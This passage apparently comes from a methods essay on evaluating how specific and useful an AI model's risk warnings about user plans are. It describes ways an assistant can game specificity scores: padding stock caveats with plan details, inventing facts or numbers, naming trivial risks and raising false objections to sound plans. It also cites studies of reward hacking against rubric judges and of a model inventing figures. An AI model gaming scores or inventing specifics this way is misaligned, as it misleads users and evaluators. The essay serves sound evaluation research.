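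Researchers who report a specificity score should also say who the raters were, what the raters could see, how many rated each risk, and how well they agreed on each question, with the type of kappa and the raw percentage. If a model did the rating, the researchers should say how well it agreed with people on the same question, both for single risks and for whole assistants. They should describe the comparison plans and explain how they chose them. They should also say how many times the assistant answered each plan, how much the results varied, and whether they treated plans or risks as independent when calculating the margin of error.

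An invented example shows that this needn't take much space:

The assistant answered 50 small-business plans three times each and named four risks per reply. For each plan, we drew eight comparison plans at random from 400 other small-business plans. Two raters labelled every risk from the first run without knowing where it came from, and they agreed on 82% of labels (unweighted kappa 0.62). In that run, 60% of risks were specific, with a 95% margin of error of 9 points that allows for correlation within plans. A model judge labelled 63%, 66% and 68% of risks as specific in the three runs. Its kappa with the raters on the first run was 0.48, and it labelled too many interchangeable risks as specific, so we use its labels only to compare runs. The prompts, plans and labels are public.

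## Can an assistant score well without naming a useful risk?

Bad warnings can get high specificity scores even if raters agree on every label. An assistant can raise its score by adding the plan's details to a stock caveat, inventing a detail, naming a rare but trivial risk, or claiming that a sound plan has a serious flaw. Each of these works on some measures but not others, so a researcher who relies on a single measure will probably miss at least one.

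### Stock caveats with added details

"Costs at 14 Mill Lane may exceed £80,000 by January" scores well on other measures besides a count of names and numbers. A reader in a matching test will pick the right plan from the address alone, and a count of repeated wording may treat the sentence as new. A researcher can catch it with the swap test after removing the address, amount and date. Conditioning on a synopsis that contains those details would also remove most of the credit.

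A sentence such as "Because the council may close your street, costs may exceed the budget" is harder to catch. The street closure looks like the reason for the risk, so a researcher might leave it in. Raters then have to decide whether a closure would raise this owner's costs rather than cut their sales. If it wouldn't raise costs, the sentence is a stock caveat with a false reason attached, and it should fail the check for truth.

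*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar habit in 11,000 reviews that five models wrote of papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. It counted how often each review mentioned a particular figure, table, section or equation. Human reviewers averaged 2.26 mentions per review. With the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-5 averaged 2.47 and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 4.96.

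To see whether reviews with more cross-references are also more specific in their criticism, the researchers split the weaknesses in the 2025 reviews into single comments. They scored each comment with RevUtil, the trained rater that Sadallah and colleagues built, and averaged the scores for each review. Reviews with no cross-references averaged 1.94 for grounding when written by humans and 2.38 when written by models. The table shows how much higher the score was in reviews with more cross-references than in the same writer's reviews with none.

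| Writer | 1 cross-reference | 2 to 5 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | +0.32 | +0.53 | +0.83 |
| OpenReviewer, a model trained on real reviews | +0.76 | +0.68 | +0.72 |
| Qwen | +0.38 | +0.51 | +0.78 |
| GPT-5 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Gemma | +0.18 | +0.06 | no reviews |
| All five models together | +0.26 | +0.55 | +0.93 |

Żurawicki and colleagues point out that the last row resembles the first, and conclude that the count is a reliable way to compare reviewers. But the combined gain of 0.93 is larger than the gain for any single model, so part of it must come from differences between models that use many cross-references and those that use few. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, extra cross-references went with only a small rise in the score.

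These results also don't show better criticism. Across the models' reviews, the number of cross-references correlated at 0.39 with grounding but only 0.14 with helpfulness. For human reviews, the figures were 0.30 and 0.06. The researchers caution that RevUtil may give higher scores for explicit references whether or not the reviewer engaged with the paper. The count is also easy to raise. A more detailed prompt nearly doubled Qwen's average, from 2.57 to 4.96, while the share of its reviews that engaged with the paper's mathematics rose only from 67% to 69%. An assistant could similarly raise its count by adding "as you say in your second paragraph" before its warning to the café owner about costs.

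### Invented details and unsupported numbers

Suppose the assistant warns the café owner that the landlord can end the lease with a month's notice, but the lease gives the landlord no such right. The warning may still do well in a matching test and in a count of repeated wording, and it may change raters' decisions. Checking it against the original plan reveals the error.

That check works only if the plan includes the lease terms. If it doesn't, raters need a third label, "can't tell", and the researcher should report how often they used it. An assistant that doesn't know the terms could ask whether the landlord can end the lease early, which is more honest and probably more useful than assuming the answer.

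Invented numbers are especially persuasive because they look like the result of a calculation. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude write parts of planning documents for a military robot vehicle that detects mines. Systems engineers had already written these documents for a teaching case, so the researchers could compare the models' text with the engineers'. They gave each model 52 prompts. The set of answers that most resembled the engineers' text came from Claude, and the researchers examined that set closely.

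| | Experts' limit | Claude's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one vehicle | $0.6 million | $383 million |
| Total cost of owning the fleet | $3,500 million | $25 million |

Claude's figure for one vehicle was about 15 times its figure for the whole fleet. Claude gave no calculation for either figure, but it used the right terms and specified which year's dollars it meant.

The researchers also found that Claude over-specified, adding demands the task didn't call for. They asked for a measure of how well the vehicle protects troops, for which the experts had used the probability of detecting a mine. Claude's answer required the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information against threats that included terrorism, natural disasters and disease. Many of its additions were relevant to military vehicles in general but not to this one.

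These models are old, the study covers a single case, and it doesn't report how often over-specification occurred. The prompts also asked for specific limits, which pushed Claude somewhat toward producing numbers. Topcu and colleagues argue that Claude should at least have warned that the numbers might be wrong. A rule that every reply must name a specific risk could similarly push an assistant toward producing specifics when a user asks about a café.

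The study also shows that resemblance to expert writing can mean little. Claude's answers first scored 0.0003 out of 1 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely machine text resembles human text. After the researchers added a length limit to each prompt, the answers scored 0.9932.

### Rare but trivial risks

The warning that the road works will delay the morning milk delivery by a few minutes is true and fits none of the comparison plans, so it gets a perfect swap score. It also scores well on pointwise mutual information and on a count of repeated wording. It scores poorly only on a test of decision relevance, because the owner would open the café in the same way after reading it.

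An assistant could name risks that are all true and specific to a café's plan, such as a late milk delivery, problems with bin collection and dust on the windows, and never mention the loss of passing trade. Overlap with the risks experts list is only weak evidence that a risk is useful. Café owners probably wouldn't list a late milk delivery among the main risks, but they also miss risks that matter.

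### Serious objections to a sound plan

Suppose the owner has planned carefully. The café will open in April, after the road works, with a break clause in the lease and enough cash to cover six months without a profit. An assistant required to name a risk might say that an April opening leaves the café dangerously dependent on summer trade. This objection depends on a detail of the plan, and an owner who believed it might postpone the opening. A test with planted flaws won't detect that an assistant objects to sound plans if every plan in the test has a flaw.

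*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a request for strictness can produce such objections. In the experiment, a user told a model about a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had missed errors, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model could save a note about the user for future sessions. The researchers used ten such messages, and each model wrote ten notes.

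In a new session, the model received its note and a request to comment briefly on a user's argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both judged all 40 arguments sound. Given the same instructions, Sonnet 4.6 found fault with 37 of 40 arguments that contained known fallacies and GPT-5.6 with 36, so they weren't approving everything. Sonnet 4.6 then classified each reply as asserting a flaw, only raising a doubt, or treating the argument as sound. Only an asserted flaw counted as a false alarm.

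Without a note, none of the five Claude models asserted a flaw in more than 4% of the sound arguments. With one, all five did so far more often:

| Model | Sound arguments in which it asserted a flaw, with the note |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% |

GPT-5.6 changed only slightly. About 92% of the Claude models' notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so these models had usually turned one complaint into a standing instruction.

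No human expert confirmed that the arguments were sound, and a short argument is simpler than a plan. But the increase doesn't depend on the labels, because the same models accepted nearly all of these arguments without a note. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With them, Sonnet 4.6 missed 26.2% of the fallacies in a separate set of arguments, up from 21.0%. A developer who makes an assistant stricter to reduce flattery may therefore get fewer missed flaws but more objections to sound arguments.

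### Counting false alarms

A *false-alarm check* measures how often an assistant raises serious objections to sound plans. Several experts independently judge a set of plans, and the researcher keeps those in which none of them finds a serious problem. The assistant receives these plans mixed with flawed ones, without labels. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans for which the assistant asserts at least one serious risk, meaning one that should make the user drop, delay or change the plan.

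No plan is free of risk, so open questions and minor warnings shouldn't count as objections. A warning that some equipment may need repair in the first year, for example, is minor. Experts should also recheck each serious objection, in case the assistant found something they had missed. If they accept the objection, the plan wasn't sound, and the researcher should move it out of the set of sound plans.

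The false-alarm rate matters a lot when most plans are reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 plans have a serious flaw, and an assistant objects to 90% of the flawed plans and 60% of the sound ones. It objects to 18 flawed plans and 48 sound ones, so only 27% of its objections are justified. If it objected to only 4% of the sound plans, 85% would be justified. The researcher has to report the objection rates for both flawed and sound plans, because an assistant that never objects has no false alarms. The test also needs a fairly large set of sound plans, since an assistant that raises no false alarms on 40 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 7%.

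Counting an assistant's criticisms doesn't work as well. Żurawicki and colleagues found that human reviewers named an average of 5.24 weaknesses in accepted papers and 5.93 in rejected ones. DeepSeek named 4.30 in accepted papers and 4.36 in rejected ones, and Qwen named 7.04 and 6.83. These two models seem to write about the same number of criticisms whatever the quality of the paper. But the counts aren't false-alarm rates, because accepted papers have real weaknesses too and a typing error counts as much as a fatal flaw.

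### Penalising common risks

The opposite error is to penalise generic risks so heavily that the assistant leaves out decisive ones, such as the missing cash reserve. Suppose it warns the original café owner about the street closure, which has a swap score of 1, and the missing reserve, which scores 0.25 because it also fits three of the four comparison plans. The reply averages 0.625, but it would score 1 without the warning about the reserve.

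To detect this, the researcher could collect plans for which experts agree that a common risk is decisive, such as 30 plans with no reserve, and count how often the assistant mentions that risk. If the count fell after training, that would show that the assistant had learned to avoid common risks along with empty ones.

Pressure to be specific can sometimes improve a common warning. For example, an assistant could tell a café owner, "You have no cash reserve, so a street closure in the first quarter could also force you to sell your first café." This connects the missing money to the owner's street and business, so it fits fewer other plans and gives the owner a better reason to act.

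### Checking truth, specificity and relevance

Combining the tests can catch all of these errors if the researcher applies them in a sensible order. Raters first check whether each risk is true of the plan. This check usually takes the least effort, and it has to come first because a false warning can still seem specific and change a decision. The researcher counts the false risks and those that raters couldn't judge, then sets them aside.

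A swap test labels each true risk as specific or generic. Raters then test the true risks for decision relevance, and the generic ones must be included. Each risk needs a new group of raters, so it will often be necessary to test a random sample of the true risks rather than all of them.

Suppose an assistant names 200 risks. Raters find that 160 are true and 24 are false, and they can't judge the other 16. The true risks might divide as follows.

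| | Changes the decision | Doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 48 | 42 |
| Generic | 12 | 58 |

The researcher would report that 80% of the named risks were true, 56% of the true ones were specific, and 38% of the true ones would change a reasonable decision. The false-alarm rate on sound plans should appear next to these figures. Throwing out the generic risks after the swap test would have removed 12 of the 60 useful warnings from the results.

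### For and against a single total

Combining the results into one score has practical advantages. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant has to pick one to release, and the usual training methods require a single reward for each answer. Separate results also let a company advertise whichever one looks best.

But a combined score can hide a serious fault. Suppose 95% of the risks one assistant names are true, 40% are specific and 45% are relevant to the decision. For a second assistant, the figures are 60%, 90% and 30%. Both average 60%, yet 40% of the second assistant's risks are false or impossible to check. Changing the weights could give the two assistants different scores, but no choice of weights is obviously right.

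Training a model on a total score makes the problem worse, according to several studies from 2026. They used *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a model judge marks as met or not met, and rewarded a model for its combined score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that in medical consultations, such training raised the coverage of the answers by 5 points but cut their appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. This happened with both sizes of model and in every repetition. The training score improved, and the damage appeared only on criteria that the researchers had left out of it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some parts of a rubric score fell as the total rose. Their remedy includes comparing a model's answers on each part separately, which they say gave steadier improvement.

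Some apparent gains come from the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the results. Early in training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that it had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

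About a fifth of the mistakes came from accepting an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the precise point. A lenient matcher makes a similar mistake when it counts a general warning about costs as identifying the missing extractor fan.

Some problems remained even with a better judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that an answer meets by including something, while its answers had become less correct, relevant and concise. "Names at least one specific risk" is also that kind of criterion, so an assistant could learn to meet it while the rest of its answer gets worse.

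None of these studies trained a model to name specific risks in plans, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. But the same mechanism could easily apply, because a specificity score also depends on a fallible judge and measures only part of what makes advice good.

It is best to publish the three results separately. A developer who needs a single number could use the share of named risks that are both true and relevant to the decision, require the same number of risks from every assistant, and reject any version whose false-alarm rate is too high. Specificity would then help explain the result but not count toward the reward. During training, a different judge should also score the answers, using plans and criteria that the training doesn't use. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent score of this kind rose and then fell while the training score kept improving, so a developer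 who watched only the training score would have seen no reason to stop training.
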